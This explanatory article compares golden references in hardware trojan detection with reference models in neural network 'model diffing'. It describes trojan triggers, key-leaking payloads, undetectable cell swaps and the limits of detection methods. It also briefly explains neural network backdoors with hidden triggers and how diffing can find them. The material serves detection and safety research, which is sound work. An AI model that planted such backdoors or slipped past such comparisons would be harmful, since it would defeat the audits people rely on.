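# Golden references in chip testing and reference models in neural network comparison

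## What are hardware trojans, golden references and model diffing?

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a computer chip that usually stays inactive until a rare event triggers it. Many tests for trojans compare measurements of a suspect chip with those of a golden reference, which is a chip or design that the engineer assumes is clean. Neural network researchers have a similar practice called model diffing. They compare two networks, often the same one before and after further training, to find differences in their internal workings or behaviour. Chip security and AI safety research developed these methods separately, but the results of both are only as reliable as the reference used.

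### From specification to finished chip

A chip starts as a specification of what it should do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers turn this into code in a hardware description language. Software tools translate the code into a netlist (a list of logic gates and the wires between them) and then into a layout, which fixes the shape and position of every transistor and wire. The layout goes to a chip factory, called a foundry, which turns it into masks (stencils through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer). Testing and packaging follow.

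One company rarely does all of this. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that most design houses no longer own a state-of-the-art factory and send their layout files to another company's. Designers also buy finished blocks of circuitry, because few firms can afford to develop every part of a large chip themselves.

A trojan can be inserted at many points. A vendor can hide one in a block it sells. A rogue employee or a corrupted design tool can add one to the design, and an interceptor can alter the layout file on its way to the foundry. At the foundry, someone can change the masks. *Hardware Trojan* (Tehranipoor, 2021), a set of lecture slides, reproduces a list of seven attack models, one for each combination in which at least one of three parties is untrusted. The parties are the vendor of bought-in blocks, the developer of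 the whole chip, and the foundry. Anyone who buys a finished chip off the shelf is in the worst position because they have to distrust all three.

Researchers differ on which parts of the design process they trust. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar (2010), in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*, trust the major commercial design tools but not bought-in blocks or libraries of standard cells, the ready-made gates used to build a circuit. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design is benign, including the tools and bought-in blocks, and that the attacker acts only after the design is handed off. Both assumptions are reasonable ways to make the problem tractable, but the choice between them determines what can serve as a reference.

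### Trigger and payload

A typical trojan has two parts. The trigger is the circuitry that detects a particular condition, and the payload is the circuitry that does the harm.

In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) added a trojan to a circuit for AES-128, a standard cipher that encrypts data in 128-bit blocks with a secret key. The trojan's trigger fires when the incoming blocks contain the numbers 500, 501, 502 and 503, in that order. A designer could build such a trigger from a comparator and a small counter that advances with each correct block and resets on a wrong one. After the fourth number, the payload switches on and stays on. It scrambles the bits of the secret key with a pseudo-random code and uses the result to drive eight extra memory cells, whose switching affects the chip's electrical behaviour. An attacker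 who knows the code can unscramble the key from outside the chip. This leaks the key through a side channel, a measurable by-product of computation such as power use, delay or electromagnetic emission. Another of their trojans makes the circuit skip encryption and output the message unchanged when the input has the value 7.

Ordinary functional testing, which feeds a chip inputs and checks its outputs against the specification, is unlikely to detect the first of these trojans. If the trigger compares all 128 bits of each block, four random blocks in a row match it with probability (2⁻¹²⁸)⁴, or 2⁻⁵¹². Trying every input is impractical even for a much simpler circuit. An adder for two 32-bit numbers with a carry bit has 2⁶⁵ possible inputs, and testing them all at 100 million a second would take about 11,700 years. Tehranipoor gives a figure of 317 years because he rounds 2⁶⁵ down to 10¹⁸.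 Even a tester who tried every input once could still miss a trigger that contains a counter, because such a trigger responds to the order of the inputs.

Even if a tester triggers the key-leaking trojan by chance, they might not notice, because a functional test checks only the encrypted output, and the trojan can leak the key without changing it.

Factories also test for manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck at one value, using tests derived from the clean circuit's netlist. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar explain that a test suite can cover every possible defect of that kind and still not guarantee that it will detect a trojan, because none of its tests were written for gates missing from that netlist.

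Some trojans have no trigger and are always active, such as a wire that an attacker has thinned so that the chip wears out early. A serious trojan can also be small. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a processor that King and colleagues modified to let an intruder log in with full privileges and no password. The changes added less than 1% to the processor's logic.

Researchers built these trojans themselves, and they also built most of the trojans they try their tests on. The usual source is Trust-Hub, a public collection of more than 120 benchmark circuits. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) notes that the collection holds several infected versions of the same host circuit, so a detector can look better than it is if its training and test data share a host.

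### Golden chips and golden designs

Testers can't count on seeing the payload take effect, so they look for other traces of the extra circuitry. To do that, they need to know what a clean chip looks like. A golden reference can be either of two different things.

A golden chip is a physical chip whose power use or delays engineers record and compare with those of other chips, a method called side-channel fingerprinting. They must first establish that the golden chip is clean. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a procedure from Agrawal and colleagues, who measure a batch of chips and then take a few of them apart, layer by layer, to confirm that they contain no trojan. Taking a chip apart destroys it, so the measurements serve as the reference. Wang and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, which is to test several randomly chosen chips exhaustively and accept them as golden if they all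 agree within the range of normal variation. This works if the attacker tampered with only some of the chips. It fails if the attacker changed the mask, because every chip then carries the same trojan and the test finds no disagreement.

A golden design is a file, such as the layout or the netlist. An inspector can strip a chip down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. This can expose a trojan added after the designers finished the file, even if every chip in the batch has it, but not a trojan already in the file. *Hardware Trojans I* (2018), lecture notes from the University of New Mexico, explains that when a trojan comes in a bought-in block, the buyer has no golden model to compare with and every chip has the trojan. Tehranipoor suggests that the buyer could treat the specification as golden instead. The buyer must then show that the block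 does everything in the specification and nothing more, but a specification does not list everything a circuit should not do.

The golden chip usually depends on the golden design, because whoever takes a chip apart to certify it needs the layout to know what the layers should look like. Trusting the chip therefore means trusting the layout file and the people and tools that produced it.

Even an excellent reference helps only with differences that the instrument can detect. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of standard cells that compute opposite results but look identical, or nearly identical, in electron-microscope images taken from the back of the chip. They swapped such cells to build a working backdoor into Ibex, an open processor core. An inspector comparing those images with the golden design, which was correct in every detail, would still have passed the chip.

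### From random weights to a fine-tuned model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which start out random. As the network processes a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token. These vectors are the activations. From the last of them the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

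pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

During pretraining, a program shows the network an enormous amount of text. At each position it computes the loss, L = −log p(the token that came next), which is large when the network gave the right token a low probability. It then shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. The resulting pretrained base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more targeted dataset, such as example conversations or human ratings of its answers.

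A "base model" is the network as it was before whichever fine-tuning is under study, so it may already have been fine-tuned extensively. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. *A paradigm of Git for models, and interpretable model diffs* borrows the vocabulary of version control, the software programmers use to track successive versions of their code, and treats fine-tuning as a fork and checkpoints as diffs. The second comparison is a little loose, because a checkpoint is a complete copy and a diff is the difference between two copies.

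Subtracting one set of weights from another is easy. The trouble is that the answer is billions of small numbers with no labels. Researchers therefore try to describe activations in terms of features, directions in activation space that each seem to stand for one concept. Roughly, an activation a is a weighted sum

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is the direction of a feature and each f says how strongly the feature is present. For any one token most of the f's are zero. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, work from the hypothesis that networks pack in more features than they have neurons by letting these directions overlap. If that is right, reading neurons one at a time will not recover the concepts. Features are also inferred quantities: another, smaller network has to learn them from the activations, and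 it can get them wrong.

A neural network can contain a backdoor, which is very like a hardware trojan. Somebody plants behaviour in the network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Networks have no equivalent of a chip's layout file, because training produces the weights directly from data and a loss, and no engineer specifies what each weight is for. An auditor who wants something to compare a network with will generally have to use another network.

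### Where the term "model diffing" came from

Researchers compared neural networks before the term "model diffing" existed. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Laakso and Cottrell were the first to do so, by comparing the distances each network puts between the same data points. From 2015, others fed the activations of one network into the later layers of another to see whether the combined network still worked, and in 2017 Raghu and colleagues introduced a measure based on statistical correlation. Much of this work yields an overall measure of how similar two networks are, but a safety reviewer wants to know what specifically differs.

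Lindsey and colleagues trace that second question to 2018 and the Clarity team at OpenAI, Chris Olah's interpretability group. Olah presented the idea as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland the following year. It reached a wider audience in November 2019 through Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which describes model diffing as a systematic way to find out how models differ in their high-level concepts. Hubinger was interested in using it during training so that an overseer could follow how a model was changing. Olah commented that the post's description was pretty accurate and gave much of the credit to colleagues.

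The name "model diffing" comes from programming. When a programmer changes a large program, the reviewer reads the diff, a list of the lines that changed, rather than the whole program again. Lindsey and colleagues, a team at Anthropic that by then included Olah, wrote that one might hope to review a model's safety similarly, by looking at how it has changed from a previously deployed model. They used a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for two networks together. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, instead took a set of features learned before fine-tuning and tracked how it shifted.

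Model diffing is appealing mostly because of its smaller scale. In *Interpretability*, written in 2021, Olah set out the enormous task of reverse-engineering whole networks into algorithms that people can understand. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, and *what we learned trying to diff base and chat models and why* argues that its effects should therefore be easier to understand than the whole model. That post uses "model diffing" only for changes that fine-tuning makes inside a network. Other researchers also use the term for differences in outputs and for comparisons between models that have no common ancestor.

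Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) explains model diffing with the example of an encyclopedia. An editor who receives next year's edition checks only the new entries, because the rest is identical to the current edition and any new errors must be in the additions. Anthropic says this approach is right for "a modified version of a trusted previous one". The trust matters because a mistake on page 40 of the current edition will also be in the new one, and an editor who checks only the changes will miss it.

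Let F(S) be the set of faults in the suspect chip or network, and F(R) the set of faults in the reference. A perfect comparison exposes every fault that only one of them has, along with all the harmless differences, but it does not expose the faults they share, F(S) ∩ F(R). An auditor can therefore be sure that the list of differences includes every fault in the suspect, and that an empty list means the suspect is clean, only if F(R) is empty. Real comparisons are imperfect, so an empty list also has to come from a method sensitive enough to have detected the fault.

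Without a trusted reference, a comparison can still help an auditor decide where to look. Anthropic's project compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen and a feature for American exceptionalism only in Llama. Neither model was the standard for the other, so people had to judge on other grounds whether either feature was a fault. A difference is evidence of a fault, and the absence of one is evidence of safety, only if the reference is trusted. Engineers can trust a golden chip because they have taken apart and inspected chips from the same batch. The question is what, if anything, could justify the same trust in a base model or an earlier checkpoint.

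## How does a golden reference expose a hardware trojan?

Two chips made from the same layout never behave identically. Temperature and pressure drift during manufacture, and masks have small flaws, so transistors differ slightly from chip to chip and from wafer to wafer. Engineers call this process variation. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, Jin and Makris (2008) put the resulting variation in signal delays at around 5%, and higher in more advanced processes.

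A serious trojan may make up a tenth of a percent of a chip's circuitry, or less. Clean chips also differ from one another, so a tester who measures one clean chip and one suspect will certainly find a difference, but that difference probably won't indicate a trojan. Before treating a difference as evidence, the tester has to know how much clean chips vary, and in what ways.

### How a chip earns golden status

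Agrawal and colleagues (2007) proposed learning this from a few chips that engineers measure and then take apart. The University of New Mexico lecture slides *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017) describe the procedure. The engineers run the same test inputs on each of these chips and turn the recordings into a statistical description of a clean chip, called the fingerprint. When they take the chips apart, they compare X-ray scans of each layer with the original mask. If everything matches, they can test the rest of the batch against the fingerprint without damaging those chips.

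Confirming that a chip is golden, meaning free of trojans, requires an inspection that destroys it. The inspection is also expensive, so testers do it on a few chips and rely on statistics for the others.

The engineers also have to choose the test inputs carefully. A part of the circuit that the tests never exercise adds little to the recordings, so a trojan there is harder to notice. But the tests must be few enough to run on every chip.

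### What a power measurement contains

UNM gives the power that a chip consumes as

P = (½CV² + QV) · f · N + I · V

Here V is the supply voltage, C the capacitance that a gate charges when it switches, Q a small extra charge lost at each switch, f the clock frequency, N the amount of switching and I the leakage current. The first part is the power the chip uses for computing. The second part, I · V, is leakage power, which the chip draws whether or not anything switches and which grows with the number of gates.

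A dormant trojan can therefore still affect the measurement. Its transistors leak, and the part of the trigger that checks incoming data may switch with every new input, even if the payload never turns on. Changing the clock speed helps separate leakage from switching. Power rises linearly with the clock frequency f, so leakage makes up a larger share of the total when the clock is slow, which makes idle extra gates easiest to notice at low speeds.

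### A trojan smaller than the differences between clean chips

The numbers in this example are invented. Five golden chips run the same test, and a tester records the current each draws at two moments, A and B. The suspect chip contains a trojan whose trigger checks the data at moment B, drawing an extra 0.5 milliamps (mA).

| Chip | Current at A (mA) | Current at B (mA) | B − A (mA) |
|---|---|---|---|
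| Golden 1 | 97.0 | 97.1 | +0.1 |
| Golden 2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | −0.1 |
| Golden 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Golden 4 | 101.5 | 101.6 | +0.1 |
| Golden 5 | 103.0 | 102.9 | −0.1 |
| Suspect | 99.0 | 99.5 | +0.5 |

At moment B the golden chips draw 100.0 mA on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 mA. The suspect has a trojan in it but draws 99.5 mA, which is within one standard deviation of that average, so it doesn't stand out from the clean chips.

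Measuring the suspect again and again does not help. Suppose each reading has a random error of 1 mA. The average of n readings has an error of 1/√n, so 10,000 readings bring it down to 0.01 mA, and the tester now knows very precisely that the chip draws 99.5 mA. What the tester still doesn't know is whether this is a 99.0 mA chip with a trojan or a clean 99.5 mA chip. Across clean chips, the variance of an averaged reading is

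σ²(process) + σ²(measurement) / n

and more readings shrink only the second term. Process variation is the noise floor, and repeated measurement of one chip can't get below it. UNM describes the problem in the same way: once averaging has removed the measurement noise, the tester has to characterise the process noise and check whether the suspect's signal departs from it.

The tester can cancel most of the process variation by subtracting A from B, as in the last column of the table, because a chip with fast, leaky transistors draws more current at both moments. Among the golden chips, the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.1 mA. The suspect's difference is 0.5 mA, five times as large. Averaging does matter here, because with single readings the measurement error in the difference would be about 1.4 mA, which would hide the trojan.

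Five golden chips are too few for much confidence, though. If the differences follow a bell curve, five chips give such a rough estimate of the spread that about one clean chip in a hundred would look as odd as this suspect. With several hundred golden chips, about one in a million would.

The subtraction also reveals this trojan only because it is more active at B than at A. A trojan that drew an extra 0.5 mA at both moments would leave the difference at zero, and the tester would need another comparison to detect it.

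### Finding the quiet directions

A real recording has far more than two moments, and nobody knows in advance which combination of them will cancel the process variation. Agrawal and colleagues found such combinations with a standard tool called the Karhunen–Loève expansion. Treat each golden chip's recording as a list of numbers xᵢ, and let x̄ be the average over k golden chips. The covariance matrix

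C = 1/(k − 1) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

records how the numbers vary together. (This C has nothing to do with the capacitance above.) Its eigenvectors vⱼ are directions, meaning particular weighted combinations of the moments, and each eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance of the golden chips along that direction. The tester then scores a suspect recording y along each direction:

zⱼ = vⱼ · (y − x̄) / √λⱼ

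A trojan that adds a signal h to the recording shifts the score by vⱼ · h / √λⱼ. A very small h can therefore produce a large score if part of it lies along a direction in which clean chips hardly vary. In the invented example, the two directions are roughly the sum A + B and the difference B − A, and the variance along the sum is more than 2,000 times the variance along the difference.

The number of golden chips limits this calculation. Recordings from k chips can vary in at most k − 1 directions, so the sample shows no variation in any other direction. Clean chips do vary in those other directions, but the sample is too small to show it. A tester who assumes they don't will raise false alarms.

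### What fingerprinting has detected

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on simulated power measurements from circuits for two ciphers, AES and RSA. They added trojans that counted clock ticks or compared values, ranging in size from 10% to 0.01% of the circuit, and simulated process variation of ±2%, ±5% and ±7.5%. According to Jin and Makris, simple analysis of the power signal was inadequate in the RSA tests because the trojans consumed so little of the total power, but the expansion separated them. The smallest trojans that Agrawal and colleagues could detect were roughly 0.1% to 0.01% of the size of the main circuit.

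That ratio is impressive, but it comes from simulations, which include only the kinds of variation that someone thought to model. Jin and Makris also judged that the method works when the trojan is relatively large and process variation relatively low. Even 0.01% leaves an attacker plenty of room on a large chip, since it amounts to 10,000 transistors on a chip with 100 million. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller trojans in chips of that size would require designers to change how they make the chips.

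Jin and Makris tried to get around the size problem by measuring delays instead of total power. A trojan that is a tiny fraction of a chip can still be a noticeable fraction of a signal path that runs through it. They simulated a circuit for DES, an older cipher, and ran 163 test patterns on its 64 outputs, which gives 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced each chip's delays to a point in three-dimensional space and drew the smallest convex surface around the points for 990 clean chips. They treated a chip as suspect if its point lay far outside the surface for any of the 64 outputs.

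With process variation of ±7.5%, the method detected all the trojans that altered a signal on its way through the chip. These were comparators that took up 0.13% of the circuit. Jin and Makris also tested a counter nearly six times as large, which monitors a signal but is not in its path. They concluded that the method needed more work for trojans of that type, so a trojan's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. They used all the clean chips to draw the surfaces, so they did not test how often a new clean chip would fall outside them.

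UNM also describes an experiment on real silicon by Aarestad and colleagues (2010), which used 45 chips from a 65-nanometre process. Each chip had 4,000 places where the researchers could switch on a small extra current to imitate a trojan. They measured the steady current at four supply points and plotted each of the six pairs of currents. Clean chips fell close to a line in each plot, and the researchers counted a chip as infected if its point lay outside three-standard-deviation limits in at least one plot. This is the same idea as subtracting A from B, but it compares places on the chip instead of moments in time.

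Chips also differed in the resistance of their power wiring, which scattered the clean points. Aarestad and colleagues had built calibration circuits into each chip to correct for this, and the correction helped them detect more of the imitation trojans, which drew between 8 and 62 microamps. Their reference was unusually good because the clean readings came from the same 45 chips with the imitation trojans switched off, which a tester can't do with a real trojan. The three-standard-deviation limit can also flag clean chips. If clean readings follow a bell curve, six plots could together flag up to 1.6% of them.

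### Comparing photographs with the golden design

Fingerprinting depends on the inspection that certifies the golden chips. If the inspectors overlook a trojan, its current becomes part of the fingerprint. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, measured how well such an inspection works on four real chips. They compared electron microscope images with the layout file, rather than X-ray scans with the mask, but the task is much the same. They assumed that an attacker could insert a trojan only at the factory or in transport, so the layout file was the golden design.

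The researchers had no chips containing trojans, and they couldn't add a trojan to a finished chip. According to *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a 2023 press release from Ruhr University Bochum, Moos had designed the four chips during doctoral research and still had the design files, so Moos altered the files instead of the chips. This creates the same kind of mismatch as comparing an altered chip with its original file. The colleagues who searched for the changes (the blue team) did not know where Moos had made them.

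Each file had ten changes at random positions, 40 in total among 3,410,580 cells. Four of the ten simulated logic that an attacker had added, with the file showing a filler cell (a blank that pads the gaps between gates) where the chip had a working gate. The other six simulated a gate that an attacker had replaced, with the file naming a different gate from the one on the chip.

The gates lie in the bottom layer of a chip, under the wiring, so the blue team imaged the chip from the back. They milled and etched away the silicon and then photographed the exposed cells, which took between 23 and 53 hours per chip. Software stitched the pictures together and aligned them with the layout. Because the stitching left a slight distortion, they had to correct the layout's perspective as well as shift and rotate it. The program then cut out the picture of each cell and checked it against the cell's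 label in the file.

To find added gates, the program looked for vias, the vertical metal connections between a cell and the wiring above it, which show up as bright dots. A filler cell has essentially none, so a supposed filler cell with many dots is suspicious. To find replaced gates, the program compared the image of each cell with a template for its type and flagged poor matches.

The template itself came from the chip. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the study's public dataset by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, provides layout files that contain only each cell's outline and an anonymous label for its type. These files don't show what a cell looks like under a microscope, so the program has to use a picture of another cell with the same label. This works as long as most cells with that label are genuine, but if an attacker replaced all of them, the template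 would also show a replaced cell.

Some of the work is still manual. Users of *ChipSuite*, the code published by the emsec team, adjust the alignment and detection thresholds by hand, and the instructions advise against spending more than a day on this. A lower threshold detects subtler changes but also flags more unmodified cells, which someone must then inspect.

Puschner and colleagues report these results:

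| Chip | Cells | Added gates found | Replaced gates found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged 517 cells, about 0.015% of the total. Ruhr University Bochum instead reports 500 false positives among more than 1.5 million standard cells, probably because it counted only the search for replaced gates, which produced 496 false positives and did not require examining the filler cells.

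This error rate is very low, but at 28 nm only 7 of the 367 flagged cells were real changes, so most of what a reviewer checks would be false alarms. A person can still get through a few hundred images, and the misses matter much more. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where the program overlooked half of the replaced gates. It found all 18 replaced gates on the larger chips, but a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%. The changes were also at random positions, whereas a real attacker would choose gates that are hard to tell apart.

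### Better pictures or better cells?

Puschner and colleagues suggested that a better microscope or better software might find the three missed changes. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, and a clean room would help. But the experiment couldn't show how much of the difficulty came from image quality and how much from gates that look alike.

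Dorschel and colleagues, whose look-alike cells and processor backdoor are described in the previous section, studied this question in 2026 using the same pictures. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples and kept a via only if most of them had it. This averaged out dust and blur, leaving a clean map of where the vias belong. They then checked whether each cell on the chip matched the map for some other type better than the map for the type named in the layout.

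This method detected all 24 replaced gates, including the three that the original search had missed, so better software was enough to find them. False positives in the search for replaced gates fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the program misclassified bright specks in the images as vias.

Dorschel and colleagues also found that the cells were part of the problem. The 28 nm chip used five pairs of cell types that have different functions but identical via maps, so even a sharper image of the vias would not distinguish them. Their backdoor in the 28 nm version of the Ibex processor needed only two swaps between such cells, which is why missing a few gates matters so much.

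They propose that the designer avoid the look-alike cells from the start. An attacker at the factory could still insert one, but only by replacing a gate that looks different, and an inspector could see that change. In their test, leaving these cells out of the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The protection seems well worth these small increases, but the designer has to exclude the cells before the chip is made.

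### What a golden reference can't settle

Changes other than look-alike gates can also escape the instrument. Pictures of the bottom layer do not show the wiring above it, so they would miss the thinned wire from the previous section that makes a chip wear out early. An attacker can also change what a transistor does by altering the silicon's doping (the traces of other elements that control how it conducts), which does not change any shape in an ordinary picture.

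Later imaging has partly solved the problem of doping. EDFA (2025), a magazine on the analysis of failed electronics, describes examining some of the doped layers of a 10 nm chip from the back with voltage contrast, a microscope technique that shows electrical differences as differences in brightness. Inspectors can therefore detect doping in principle, but they have to look for it specifically. The same article calls taking apart a whole chip at 10 nm and below a significant challenge, so even ordinary inspection is getting harder.

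Side-channel measurements can also miss trojans. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan (2014) built a trojan that advanced fingerprinting could not detect while it was dormant. They did this with power gating, which cuts the power supply to part of a circuit.

Inspectors can also miss tampering that affects only some of the chips in a batch, because inspection destroys the chip and gives direct evidence only about the chips destroyed. If an attacker alters one chip in a hundred and the inspectors take apart ten chosen at random, the probability that all ten are clean is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. They would have to destroy roughly 300 chips to have a 95% chance of including an altered one.

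Fingerprinting handles this better because it tests every chip that goes into use. It can also work well with inspection. Inspectors establish that a few chips are clean, and fingerprinting compares the others with them. But a pass shows only that a chip resembles the clean ones in the measurements taken, to within process variation. A trojan also passes if its effect is smaller than that variation in every direction of the measurement space.

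Neither inspection nor fingerprinting detects a trojan that was already in the golden design. If the trojan in the invented example had been there from the beginning, all five golden chips would draw the extra 0.5 mA at moment B. The average difference between B and A would then be 0.5 mA, so the infected suspect would match it, and a chip without the trojan would fail the test.

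## How are chips tested when none can be trusted?

If an attacker alters the mask, every chip made from it carries the trojan, so there is no clean chip to fingerprint. In *A Sensor-Assisted Self-Authentication Framework for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2012), Li, Davoodi and Tehranipoor point out that altering the layout file on its way to the foundry has the same effect. They add that even a chip that passes unusually thorough testing may not be golden, because the tests may never have activated the trojan.

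Having a few clean chips made elsewhere rarely solves the problem. *LASCA* (Vakil, Behnia and colleagues, 2020) notes that only one or a few foundries offer the most advanced processes, and the designer may trust none of them. A small batch from a trusted foundry usually costs too much. Foundries' processes also differ so much that a clean chip from one can't serve as a reference for a chip from another.

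Researchers have developed golden-free tests, which need no trusted chip to compare against. The tester still has to estimate how a clean chip behaves, using a simulation, another part of the same chip, or the pattern of the measurements.

### Calculating how a clean chip would behave

A designer who trusts the design can simulate it. But a simulation assumes particular manufacturing conditions, and the factory's conditions may be different by the time the chips are made.

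*Hardware Trojan Detection through Golden Chip-Free Statistical Side-Channel Fingerprinting* (Liu, Huang and Makris, 2014) describes a way to test chips without a trusted one, using process control monitors. These small test structures, usually already present on the chip or in the strips of wafer between chips, show how the manufacturing process is running. The tester simulates clean chips under many manufacturing conditions and learns which monitor readings go with which side-channel measurements. The tester then uses readings from the real monitors to predict the side-channel measurements of a clean chip from this production run. A statistical model of rare but normal chips sets the boundary for clean measurements, and any chip whose measurements fall outside it is suspect.

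Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulated chip normally draws 100 mA, but 103 mA when its monitor runs 2% fast. A real chip whose monitor runs 2% fast draws 103.5 mA. The extra 0.5 mA is unexplained, and the tester found it without measuring a clean chip. Whether 0.5 mA is suspicious depends on how much clean chips differ from the prediction.

*Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, a dissertation from the University of Texas at Dallas, reports that measurements from real chips verified the method. The trojans in this work are subtle. For example, in *Hardware Trojans In Wireless Cryptographic Ics*, Liu, Jin and Makris (2013) used 40 chips to study one that leaks an AES key by radio while staying within the margins that process variation allows.

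Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues (2017), in *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise*, object that the method needs a precise model of process variation, which is hard to get. Vakil and colleagues add that the monitors are few and simple. The monitors track whether a chip is fast or slow overall, but not how each type of gate and each layer of wiring behaves.

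The tester's evidence also comes from the foundry under suspicion, which makes the monitors and normally provides the process model. If the foundry overstated its process variation, the tester would draw a wider clean region, and a chip with a trojan would be more likely to fall inside it.

### Correcting the predicted delays

In LASCA, Vakil and colleagues apply a similar idea to delays and assume that the foundry has put the trojan in every chip. A trigger adds an electrical load to the wire it watches, which slows the gate driving that wire. A payload adds at least one gate to the path it interferes with. Design software already predicts the delay of every path, so a path that is slower than predicted might contain a trojan.

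The predictions are poor, and the errors tend to help the attacker. Designers allow for the worst voltage drops, which never occur on most paths, and the foundry keeps improving its process after publishing its models. Many paths therefore run faster than predicted, and an attacker can add delay up to the difference without making a path look slow.

To correct the predictions, the tester first measures each path's actual delay by raising the clock speed in small steps until the path fails. A small neural network is given 48 facts about each path, such as the number of gates of each strength and the length of wire in each metal layer, and learns to predict the difference between the software's predicted delay and the measured one. The tester sorts the chips into fast, normal and slow groups, trains a network for each group, and averages each path's delay over the chips in the group. A path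 is suspect if its average delay exceeds the corrected prediction by more than four standard deviations of the network's error.

Averaging over N chips divides the random variation by √N (the paper's figure of N is too optimistic), so using 100 chips reduces it tenfold. The trojan's delay doesn't average out, because every chip has the trojan and the delay is the same in all of them. In the fast group, the threshold was between 27 and 39 picoseconds. A simple two-input gate takes 45 picoseconds, so the method can detect a single added gate.

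In simulations of three circuits, Vakil and colleagues detected 80% to 89% of payloads. They detected fewer of the triggers, which affect delay less, but a tester needs to find only one part of a trojan. The false-positive rates are hard to interpret because the results table lists them as 0.11 to 0.39 and labels them percentages, but some of the detection rates in the same table are clearly fractions. With a threshold of four standard deviations, 0.11% is much more plausible than 11%. Even at 0.11%, the test would flag about 20 clean paths in a circuit with 20,000.

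The network has to learn from the suspect chips because there are no others. Vakil and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding 20 and then 40 trojan-affected paths to training sets of thousands of paths, and detection hardly changed. This suggests that the method can tolerate a trojan that slows a few paths. But if a malicious change slowed thousands of paths in a regular way, the network would learn the slowdown as part of the manufacturing process and correct for it.

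The tester's equipment also can't time the shortest paths, so Vakil and colleagues leave those to power measurements. Vakil's later dissertation, *Golden-Chip Free Side Channel Delay Analysis Test* (2021), extends the approach to recycled chips.

### Comparing one part of a chip with another

A tester can rely less on simulation by measuring something on the same chip that should vary in the same way as the suspect circuit. Li and colleagues build sensors into the chip for this purpose. Before manufacture, software finds short chains of gates that occur repeatedly in the design and places a copy of each in empty space nearby. Because the copy has similar gates in a similar place, process variation should speed up or slow down both chains by about the same amount.

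After manufacture, the tester measures the sensors and uses the results to predict a range for each path's delay, with simulation filling in any part of the path that no sensor matches. The tester then measures the path itself. If the predicted and measured ranges do not overlap, there is probably a trojan. A path slower than predicted suggests that the trojan is in the path, while a faster one suggests that it is in the sensor, where the extra delay has made the prediction too high.

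Li and colleagues simulated ten circuits, with 10,000 virtual chips for each, and trojans whose delay was 3% to 10% of the circuit's. They detected 50% to 85% of the trojans in the design's own paths with sensors, and 48% to 75% using predictions made without any sensors. The sensors raised the detection rate by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the circuit, so most of the detection came from the simulation model. When the trojan was in a sensor, the researchers detected it in 58% to 97% of cases.

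An attacker who slows both the path and its sensor moves both ranges in the same direction, so they are more likely to overlap. Li and colleagues describe this case but give no detection rate for it. Overlapping ranges don't show that a path is clean. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the test was inconclusive whenever the ranges overlapped on an infected path.

Many designs already contain paths that can serve as each other's reference. Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava (2022), in *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection*, look for pairs of paths that run through the same types of gates. They plot the delay of one path against the delay of the other for many chips. Variation between chips moves the points along a straight line, while an extra gate in one of the paths moves the point off it. Gates close together on a chip tend to vary alike, so the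 software gives priority to paths that are near each other. It adds gates to create a matching pair where the design has none.

They simulated nine small circuits, with 500 clean and 500 infected versions of each. In each circuit, even the worst pair detected at least 99% of the trojans and had a false positive rate of no more than 3%. These rates are for single pairs, though, and a clean chip fails if any of its pairs does. One circuit had 13 pairs. If each failed independently at the worst pair's 3% rate, about a third of clean chips would fail.

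The comparison also misses a trojan if the attacker inserts the same gate in both paths. Vaikuntapu and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have at best a 1 in 185,000 chance of picking the right pair, but this assumes that the attacker is guessing. A foundry has the layout, so someone there who also knows how the designer selects pairs could run the same procedure and get much the same list.

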